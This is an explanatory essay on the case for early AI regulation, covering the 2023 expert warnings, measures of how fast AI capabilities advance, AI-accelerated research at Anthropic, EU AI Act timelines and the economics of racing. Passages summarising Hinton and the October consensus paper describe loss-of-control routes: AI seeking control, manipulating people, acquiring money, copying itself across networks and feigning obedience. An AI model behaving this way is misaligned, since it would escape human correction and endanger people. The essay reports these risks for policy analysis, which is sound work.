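# Rapid AI progress, existing social problems and the case for early regulation

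## What experts warned in 2023, and what they asked for

The case for early regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is that governments should adopt binding rules before they have fully observed the harms those rules address. This argument reached a wide public in 2023. Between March and November, some of the scientists who founded the modern field, several heads of AI companies, and eventually 28 countries and the European Union signed warnings about AI. They expected AI to worsen existing harms such as discrimination and false information. Many also warned of catastrophe, up to human extinction. Most thought public oversight was falling behind, though they disagreed considerably about the remedy.

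The warnings mainly concern *frontier AI models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems each did one job. In the spring of 2023 the most capable model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Developers train such a model by running a learning procedure over enormous quantities of data on specialised chips. The amount of calculation this takes is the model's *training compute*, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as additions or multiplications.

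An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, with little human direction. The systems of 2023 had little of this autonomy, but companies were working on it. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One route to it that recurs in the 2023 documents is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions.

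### The pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google

The first document, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, won the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three research scientists at Google's laboratory DeepMind also signed. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures, although it admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*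 (2023) that people had maliciously added false names in the first days and that not all the real signatories agreed with it.

The signatories put their fears as four questions. Two were about familiar social problems, asking whether to let machines flood the public's sources of information with propaganda and whether to automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. The other two were about catastrophe, asking whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The signatories also wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

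The pause got the headlines, but the signatories wanted something to happen during it. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. In parallel, developers were to help policymakers build

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI,
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power,
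- watermarks and other ways of telling real content from synthetic,
- a system of auditing and certification,
- liability for harm that AI causes,
- public funding for technical safety research, and
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

As a piece of drafting the central request was loose. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the text neither defined the "power" of a model nor explained how anyone would verify a pause. On the first point the institute replied that most researchers regarded training compute as a good proxy, so a pause could cover training runs above some threshold. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who opposed the whole idea, told his followers on Twitter that nobody could realistically implement it without government enforcement.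 (Other early critics objected that the letter inflated the technology and drew attention away from harms already happening.)

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign either. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and a third colleague for work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. He told Allyn (2023), a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, that the letter made no sense to him because the research would go ahead in China if it stopped in America. At the start of May he left Google to speak freely. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that his more immediate worries were fake text and images so common that the average person could no longer tell what was true, and a job market in which AI "takes away the drudge work" and then possibly much more. He also found it hard to see how anyone would stop bad actors from using the technology.

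His larger fear was about control. At a conference that week, which Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, wrote up, Hinton reasoned as follows. Sooner or later somebody will give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals. Gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose, so a capable system will arrive at it. And a system much more intelligent than people, having absorbed everything they ever wrote about manipulation, would not need to operate machinery itself, since it could persuade people to do so. He had also changed his mind about timing. He told Allyn that he used to put AI of greater general intelligence than a person 30 to 50 years away, and now thought it might be five. (In March he had told another interviewer "20 years or less" for general-purpose AI, so the five is best read as the near end of a wide range.)

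Hinton had little to offer on remedies. "I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push, but I don't," he told the conference. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, reported his suggestion of a treaty on weaponised AI modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and noted that the convention had not prevented likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria. Hinton did think that companies should not scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them. The letter he had refused to sign proposed nearly the same thing, but he did not believe that rival companies and countries would stop because someone asked.

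### One sentence, and two Senate hearings

On 30 May, a second non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a statement short enough to avoid such disputes. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

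DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers added a preamble explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the sentence should open up discussion. That aim explains why the statement was so short. The signatures show that people at the top of the field took extinction seriously enough to sign publicly, but not how likely they thought it was, and they commit nobody to any measure. The call for policy came from the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, in the press release. He named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, compared AI with pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place".

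On 16 May, two weeks before the statement, a US Senate subcommittee heard from Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus. Its chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording of an AI imitating his voice, then said that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had also written the words. The opening argument, reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), was based on a past failure and needed no speculation about superhuman machines. It described what had happened when "technology outpaces regulation": the exploitation of personal data, the spread of disinformation and deeper inequality.

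Altman told the Senate Judiciary hearing that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). When senators of both parties discussed a national AI regulator, he supported the idea, according to *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

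Russell, Bengio and Amodei testified before the same subcommittee at the July hearing. Russell described his subject as how to keep power "forever" over entities that will eventually become more powerful than people (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the witnesses about immediate threats to elections, which his office put first in its account of the day, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. In *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, Aguirre (2023) wrote on behalf of the Future of Life Institute that AI could worsen discrimination and disinformation now and could bring existential risk later, and that Congress should regulate immediately, before the damage became irreparable.

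### The October paper

Earlier warnings had come as slogans, interviews and testimony. The fullest statement of the argument appeared on 24 October, when Bengio and Hinton published a short consensus paper with 22 others, including Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and four scholars at Chinese universities. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* began with the speed of AI development. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten; four years later AI systems were writing software and producing photorealistic scenes on demand. Technology companies had the cash to multiply the size of their latest training runs by 100 to 1,000. AI was starting to help with its own development, and the researchers saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They concluded that people must "take seriously the possibility" that general-purpose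 systems will outperform humans in many critical domains within this decade or the next. Slower progress would not refute this conclusion, because it concerns what governments should prepare for.

They warned that, without careful design and deployment, AI threatens to amplify social injustice, erode social stability and weaken the shared understanding of reality on which societies rest. It could enable large-scale crime and terrorism. In the hands of a few powerful actors, it could entrench global inequities or make possible automated warfare, mass manipulation tailored to individuals, and pervasive surveillance. They regarded misinformation and algorithmic discrimination as already evident. They did not list unemployment among the social harms, which is odd given how prominent it was in March and May. They discussed cheap AI labour only as a step towards loss of control. Companies, governments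 and militaries that paid humans to check every AI decision would lose to rivals that did not, and so would hand over important roles one by one. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), in a notice with the same title as the paper, reprinted a passage from a policy supplement that does name rapid job displacement.

In the paper's other route to loss of control, malicious people might deliberately build autonomous systems with undesirable goals, or well-meaning developers might build them by accident. Such systems could gain people's trust, acquire money and copy themselves across networks as computer worms do. The researchers warned that both routes could ultimately lead to large-scale loss of life and the "marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

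One sentence joins the two halves of the paper: "Present and emerging risks often share similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions." If that is right, a government need not choose between protecting a job applicant from a biased algorithm today and protecting everyone from an uncontrollable system later, because the same institutions could do both. The claim is somewhat plausible on the paper's own terms. The technical problems it lists include models whose reasoning nobody can inspect and models that behave unpredictably in new situations, which are problems for a hospital now as well as for an army in ten years. But the researchers mostly asserted the overlap, supporting it only with a magazine article that one of them had co-written and a collection of policy proposals from the Center for AI Safety. The word "often" also leaves unclear which harms share no mechanism with the catastrophic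 ones.

Then come the requests. The best known concerns money: major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The researchers called this "comparable" to funding for capabilities. (If all the rest goes to capabilities, a third is half as much.) They gave no calculation for the fraction beyond an appeal to the stakes. They were more specific about what the money should buy, namely research on

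- overseeing systems able to produce false but convincing output,
- making systems behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions,
- understanding their inner workings,
- detecting dangerous abilities earlier, and
- preparing for failures so far known mainly from theory, such as a system that feigns obedience.

For governments they proposed measures that grow heavier with the danger:

- National institutions should have technical expertise and the authority to act quickly, and should spare small, predictable models and academic research from undue bureaucracy.
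- Regulators should require developers to register models and report incidents, should protect whistleblowers, and should monitor model development and the use of supercomputers.
- Regulators should get access to advanced systems before release, to test whether they can replicate themselves, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible.
- National and international safety standards should depend on what a model can do, and frontier developers should answer in law for harms that they could reasonably foresee and prevent.
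- For exceptionally capable future models, governments must be ready to license development, to pause it in response to worrying capabilities, to control access, and to demand security that can withstand hackers working for a state.

Until such rules existed, companies should publish *if-then commitments*: promises to take named safety measures if a model shows a named dangerous capability.

The list looks lopsided compared with the harms described at the start of the paper. Nearly everything on it applies to a handful of frontier developers. It omits watermarking and institutions for dealing with economic disruption, both of which the March signatories had wanted, and includes nothing aimed at employers or agencies that use ordinary algorithms to sort applicants. The programme is designed around catastrophic harms, although existing social harms are part of the case for it.

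Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published a revised version in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, with a 25th author and the word "extreme" in its title. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* added figures on speed. Every year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If the three gains simply compound, what a leading developer could achieve with its training budget would grow roughly tenfold each year. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

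Two of the new proposals respond to the objection that nobody knows how fast AI will advance. Rules could take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones, and relax if progress slows. Developers could also carry the burden of proof by submitting a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Bengio and colleagues thought safety cases were politically workable even among people who disagree about AI's future, because it is easier to show that a weaker system is safe.

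### The Bletchley Declaration

A week after the October paper, the British government gathered 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they accepted much of the researchers' diagnosis. They acknowledged significant risks in housing, employment, education and justice, where AI was already in use, and affirmed the need to address bias, privacy and fairness. In frontier AI, they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", though the declaration does not use the word "extinction".

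The governments were much more cautious about what to do. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies, which might differ from country to country. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. Nobody took on a binding duty, and the governments commended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

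The summit did produce institutions. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched an AI Safety Institute to build public capacity for testing, and that Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science. The second edition of that report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), narrows the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The declaration's full range of issues, from housing to bioweapons, has proved hard to cover in one scientific process.

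### The argument in five steps

No document of 2023 sets the argument out as a chain of premises, and some contain only one link (the sentence of 30 May is about catastrophe and nothing else). Put together, they come to this:

1. AI capabilities are advancing fast and may keep doing so.
2. More capable AI worsens harms that societies already suffer, such as discrimination, false information and concentrated power.
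3. The same progress can lead to catastrophe, through people who misuse AI or through loss of control.
4. Oversight lags behind, and developers will not close the gap alone. Competition pushes them to cut corners, and much of the cost is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who choose the activity and profit from it. Bengio and colleagues compared it with manufacturers who release waste into rivers.
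5. Some of the harms cannot be undone, so waiting for them to appear is costly.

Therefore governments should regulate now.

Anyone who accepts the second and fourth steps already has a reason to regulate AI, with or without catastrophe. The reason to hurry comes mostly from the fifth step, which applies far better to the catastrophes in the third step than to the social harms in the second. If a faulty algorithm rejects an applicant, a court can compensate the applicant and an engineer can correct the algorithm, but neither remedy is possible after extinction. Some social harms, such as a lasting concentration of power, may also be hard to reverse. Still, a reader who doubts the catastrophes should find the conclusion much less urgent.

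The fifth step also includes an implicit comparison. Bengio and colleagues made it explicit in the *Science* version, writing that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", but they estimated neither. Preparation can mean anything from a reporting form to a ban, so the claim is easy to accept for a reporting form but needs much more support for a ban.

### A pause, a licence or a reporting duty

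Experts who called for early regulation in 2023 asked for quite different things. The March signatories wanted all frontier developers to pause immediately, whatever tests of the next model might show. The October proposal instead called for governments to license models and have the power to pause development if a model showed worrying capabilities. Bengio, Russell, Harari and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield supported both, so the two are compatible, but they rest on different evidence. An immediate pause makes sense only if the next model is already too risky to train, whereas the October proposal assumes only that regulators can recognise a dangerous model when one arrives, which is also a demanding assumption. Hinton may also have found the October proposal easier to support because it included international agreements to address racing between countries, which he had given as his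 reason for not signing in March.

Altman's proposed regulator would have monitored the few largest companies and let them continue training. The governments at Bletchley agreed only to shared research, national policies and voluntary openness. Russell thought that was too little. When the *Science* version came out, he complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, he called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". The university's release compared the new US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

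## Why AI capabilities move faster than oversight

The claim that oversight lags behind AI compares speeds of change, and three kinds of change are easy to confuse. *Capability* is what AI can do. *Adoption* is how widely people and firms use it. *Adaptation* is how far laws, institutions and habits have adjusted to it. For example, capability rises when a model learns to draft contracts, adoption rises when law firms start using the model, and adaptation comes when courts settle who is responsible for a clause that the model made up. These steps can happen years apart.

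The speed of AI progress matters separately from the level AI has reached, because institutions take time to adapt. A government has to notice a change, decide what to do about it, hire inspectors, write technical standards and give companies time to comply. Suppose these stages take L months in total and some capability doubles every T months. By the time the rule applies, the capability has grown by a factor of 2^(L/T), whatever its starting level. Institutions could eventually catch up with today's models, however capable, if progress stopped and nothing irreversible happened in the meantime, but while progress continues, a government that needs four years to respond to each change will stay four years behind. Legal scholars call this the *pacing problem*, the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it.

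Overseers are slow even to notice new AI capabilities. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and its leaders had to publish an interim update before the year was over. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that the best systems had gone from about 5% to about 25% in that time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. Those scores are now long out of date. The gains came largely without bigger training runs, so an official who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed most of them.

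### Measuring the speed

The most quoted measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this unit is needed: models master each new test so quickly that no single test covers more than a few years of progress. Human working time puts very different tests on one scale.

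METR assembled tasks ranging from single steps in software work, which take a person a few seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. It timed skilled people on them, ran each model on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

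The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a k of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would still complete about 40% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven seconds. The fit isn't reliable that far out. Still, an employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised cares about the horizon at a success rate much closer to 99% than to the 50% used in headlines.

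METR measures the speed of progress by plotting models' 50% horizons against their release dates. Its original estimate, covering six years of models, was that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, though it noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its task set, removed flawed ones, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. However, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, includes a forecast that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

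The method has two large weaknesses. First, it needs tasks that the best model fails, and METR is running out of them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, which left its score without a firm upper bound and made it impossible to tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Second, the tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, and much human work is none of these. People still share the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, and *Against the METR graph*, a critique in Transformer, starts from that habit. The data come mostly from software work, so they cannot support such a broad claim.

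A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many tests and does not depend on human working time. It uses item response theory, the statistical method behind school exams in which pupils sit different papers. Each model gets a capability C, each test gets a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score on a test is a logistic function of a × (C − D). A model that has taken only some of the tests can therefore still get a capability estimate, as the notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. Because the index's unit is arbitrary, a 15-point gain means that a model has become more capable, but it can't be converted into a percentage improvement.

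Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, it put the rate over the previous two years at 14 points a year. So progress in publicly released models sped up once, in 2024, and has since continued at a steady rate that is fast enough to cause the pacing problem.

### When AI does AI research

The pace could keep increasing if AI systems took over building their successors. Most of the evidence for this comes from the laboratories themselves, and Anthropic has published the most. It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In September it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these percentages.

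Writing eight times as much code does not make a researcher eight times as productive. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the actual gain using several standard economic models, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In all of them, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. In the simplest model of this kind, research output is proportional to code^w × (other work)^(1−w), where w is the weight of coding. If other work is unchanged, eight times the code doubles output when w is one third and raises it 2.8-fold when w is one half. These results depend entirely on the assumption about code quality, since an agent can easily produce eight times as many lines by writing wordy code. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

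Staff's own estimates are an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools (95% interval: 2% to 39%), but believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) thinks that developers probably do gain from AI now, but calls its newer data "only very weak evidence" for how much, because it had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. So when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) also examined the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and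 found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's size and framing.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (quoted in full in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

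The main calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which draws mostly on internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the present speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

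The estimated doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to tests than those of its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's concern that growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. There are also reasons to think the figure is too low, including that further automation could speed up progress again.

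The acceleration looks likely, but the factor of two is a best guess, and the speedup comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an AP story in ETV Bharat, METR understands that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within twelve months, but it isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

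If the pace of progress at one leading developer has doubled, regulators who take three years to write a law now have to account for six years' worth of progress at the old rate.

### The case that there is time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument against this alarm, which is that capability is the wrong thing to watch. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to affect society through the same slow stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, a few users try the products, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Progress in the first stage can be very rapid without speeding up the last.

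Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the factory floor around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be limited in the same way by how fast people and organisations change. They expect adoption to be even slower where errors are dangerous, because hospitals and banks need evidence that a system works and regulators often demand it. They mention a tool for predicting sepsis that an American supplier of hospital software had sold widely. It missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

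If they are right, society has years to see harms emerge and respond with ordinary policy. They recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure, and oppose drastic restrictions designed for a superintelligence that may never come.

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) by August 2024, and noted that this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A year later Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists behind the survey, found that 55% of working-age adults used generative AI and that it was used in 5.7% of working hours. Adoption has been broad, and faster than it was for the personal computer, but the technology is still used in only a small share of working hours.

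Other indicators move much faster. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold on an annualised basis in early 2026. Revenue is a rough guide to adoption, since one heavy user can pay as much as a thousand light ones, but customers don't usually increase their spending this much on products they don't find useful. In software, the field where AI works best, 47% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they used AI tools every day, and Google says that AI generates half of its new code.

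So how much time does slow adoption buy? It depends on the harm. A biased hiring tool hurts people in proportion to how many employers use it, and there slow adoption really does leave time to adapt. But a harm that needs only one user can arrive with the capability. If a model can help someone break into a power company's computers, it makes no difference that most accountants have never tried it. (Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders get the same tools, which helps only if the defenders are quick to adopt them.)

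AI research is the other awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it, and its staff understand the model better than anyone else. METR's findings suggest that adoption within these companies has been quick. It is less certain whether this matters outside them, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and regards the link to broader abilities as uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor's case about the pace of change is strong for most workplaces but much weaker for the few companies that the warnings of 2023 were mainly aimed at.

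### How long a law takes: the EU AI Act

Lawmaking is the most visible part of the lag, and the European Union's AI Act, which puts heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, is a well-documented example. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, halfway through the process, and legislators had to add rules for such models to a text designed around intended purposes. The Parliament settled its position in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about 39 months after the proposal.

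In 39 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 48-fold (2^(39/7)), and one that doubles every four months grows about 860-fold (2^(39/4)). METR's original data allow a rough check. METR gave GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the proposal, a horizon of about nine seconds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader when the Act entered into force, had a horizon of about eighteen minutes. That increase, about 120-fold, falls between the two figures because the faster doubling seems to have begun only in 2024. The 860-fold figure better describes the growth that would occur before a law begun now entered into force, if the faster pace held and the law took as long.

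These ratios show how much a technology can change while legislators are writing a law to regulate it. An official who in 2021 pictured software that did one job had no good reason to ask what happens when software plans its own work for an afternoon. But a model with a horizon 120 times longer is not 120 times more harmful. The tasks are mostly software engineering, whereas harm depends on what the model knows about subjects such as viruses or banking, what it has access to, who is using it, and what safeguards surround it. Cloning a voice to trick a pensioner is a short task, and rejecting a job applicant is even shorter, while a model might work for days on a harmless spreadsheet.

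The Act's duties apply in stages after its entry into force. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. The duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, chiefly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. The delay for the first group is 16 months, enough for a roughly fivefold increase at the slower doubling rate and a sixteenfold increase at the faster one. The Act's full duties will apply to employers' screening software more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

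The postponement took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so European institutions can legislate quickly when a deadline is near and the affected companies want the change. Some of the lag is therefore a choice, and faster procedures won't help a government that hasn't decided whether to move faster. Satariano and Kang's *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* describes a meeting of senior EU officials in September 2026 at which the bloc's new AI czar, the chair of Siemens, outlined how Europe could use AI for economic gain while others raised safety concerns. It also reports little urgency among lawmakers in the United States.

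### Staff, money and private knowledge

A law also needs people to apply it, and there are too few of them. One sign of this is the gap between the budgets of the American AI institute and the Food and Drug Administration. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, had about 125 staff in 2025, and it also has to promote the use of AI.

METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Supervising five developers that closely all year would take about a dozen investigators. Any large country could afford to pay them, but recruiting them would be harder, because frontier developers want to hire the same people who are qualified to judge their research, and public salaries compete poorly with what developers offer. During the assessment, METR had to disclose that one member of its team had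 discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. (A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.) Still, money could reduce this cause of the lag more directly than any other.

More money does less to give overseers information that only developers have. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models behind METR's findings were unreleased, with training runs that had finished between July and October. The technical document for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's released models, had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding the newer models. Anyone who could test only released models would have seen older systems and a lower estimate of the acceleration.

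Developers publish accounts of their own risks, but outsiders who see only the public version can't easily tell how complete it is. METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR also judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

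Even METR's access had conditions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and according to METR, it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also turned down a few data requests. Bot Mutiny noted that midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

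Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He wrote that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable argument for not telling the public, since METR's concern is that development is speeding up, but a poor one for withholding the information from a government office that can keep secrets. thezvi therefore wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. For now, outsiders learn only what a developer agrees to show them, and it is unusual for a developer to show as much as Anthropic has.

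### Why a firm that wants to slow down speeds up

The last cause of the lag is competition, which explains why developers do not close the gap themselves. Suppose two firms share a market worth 10. Each can test its models thoroughly before using or selling them, or it can hurry. If both move at the same pace, they get 5 each. If only one hurries, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Hurrying costs the firm 2 in expected accidents and costs everybody else 6. The numbers are invented, but their order is what matters.

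| | Firm B is careful | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5, others lose 0 | A gets 2, B gets 6, others lose 6 |
| Firm A hurries | A gets 6, B gets 2, others lose 6 | A gets 3, B gets 3, others lose 12 |

If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 6 by hurrying and 5 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 3 by hurrying and 2 by being careful. So A hurries whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 3 each, although both would have preferred the 5 each they would have got if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm considers the losses to everyone else, which are the externality.

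With these numbers, a fairly small penalty would change the outcome. If a rule made each firm bear slightly more than 1 of the 6 units of harm that its hurry causes other people, being careful would become the better choice in both cases. The firms might welcome such a rule because it would also bind their rivals. This is the logic behind company heads asking for regulation, although a large company would also benefit from a rule that only large companies can afford to follow.

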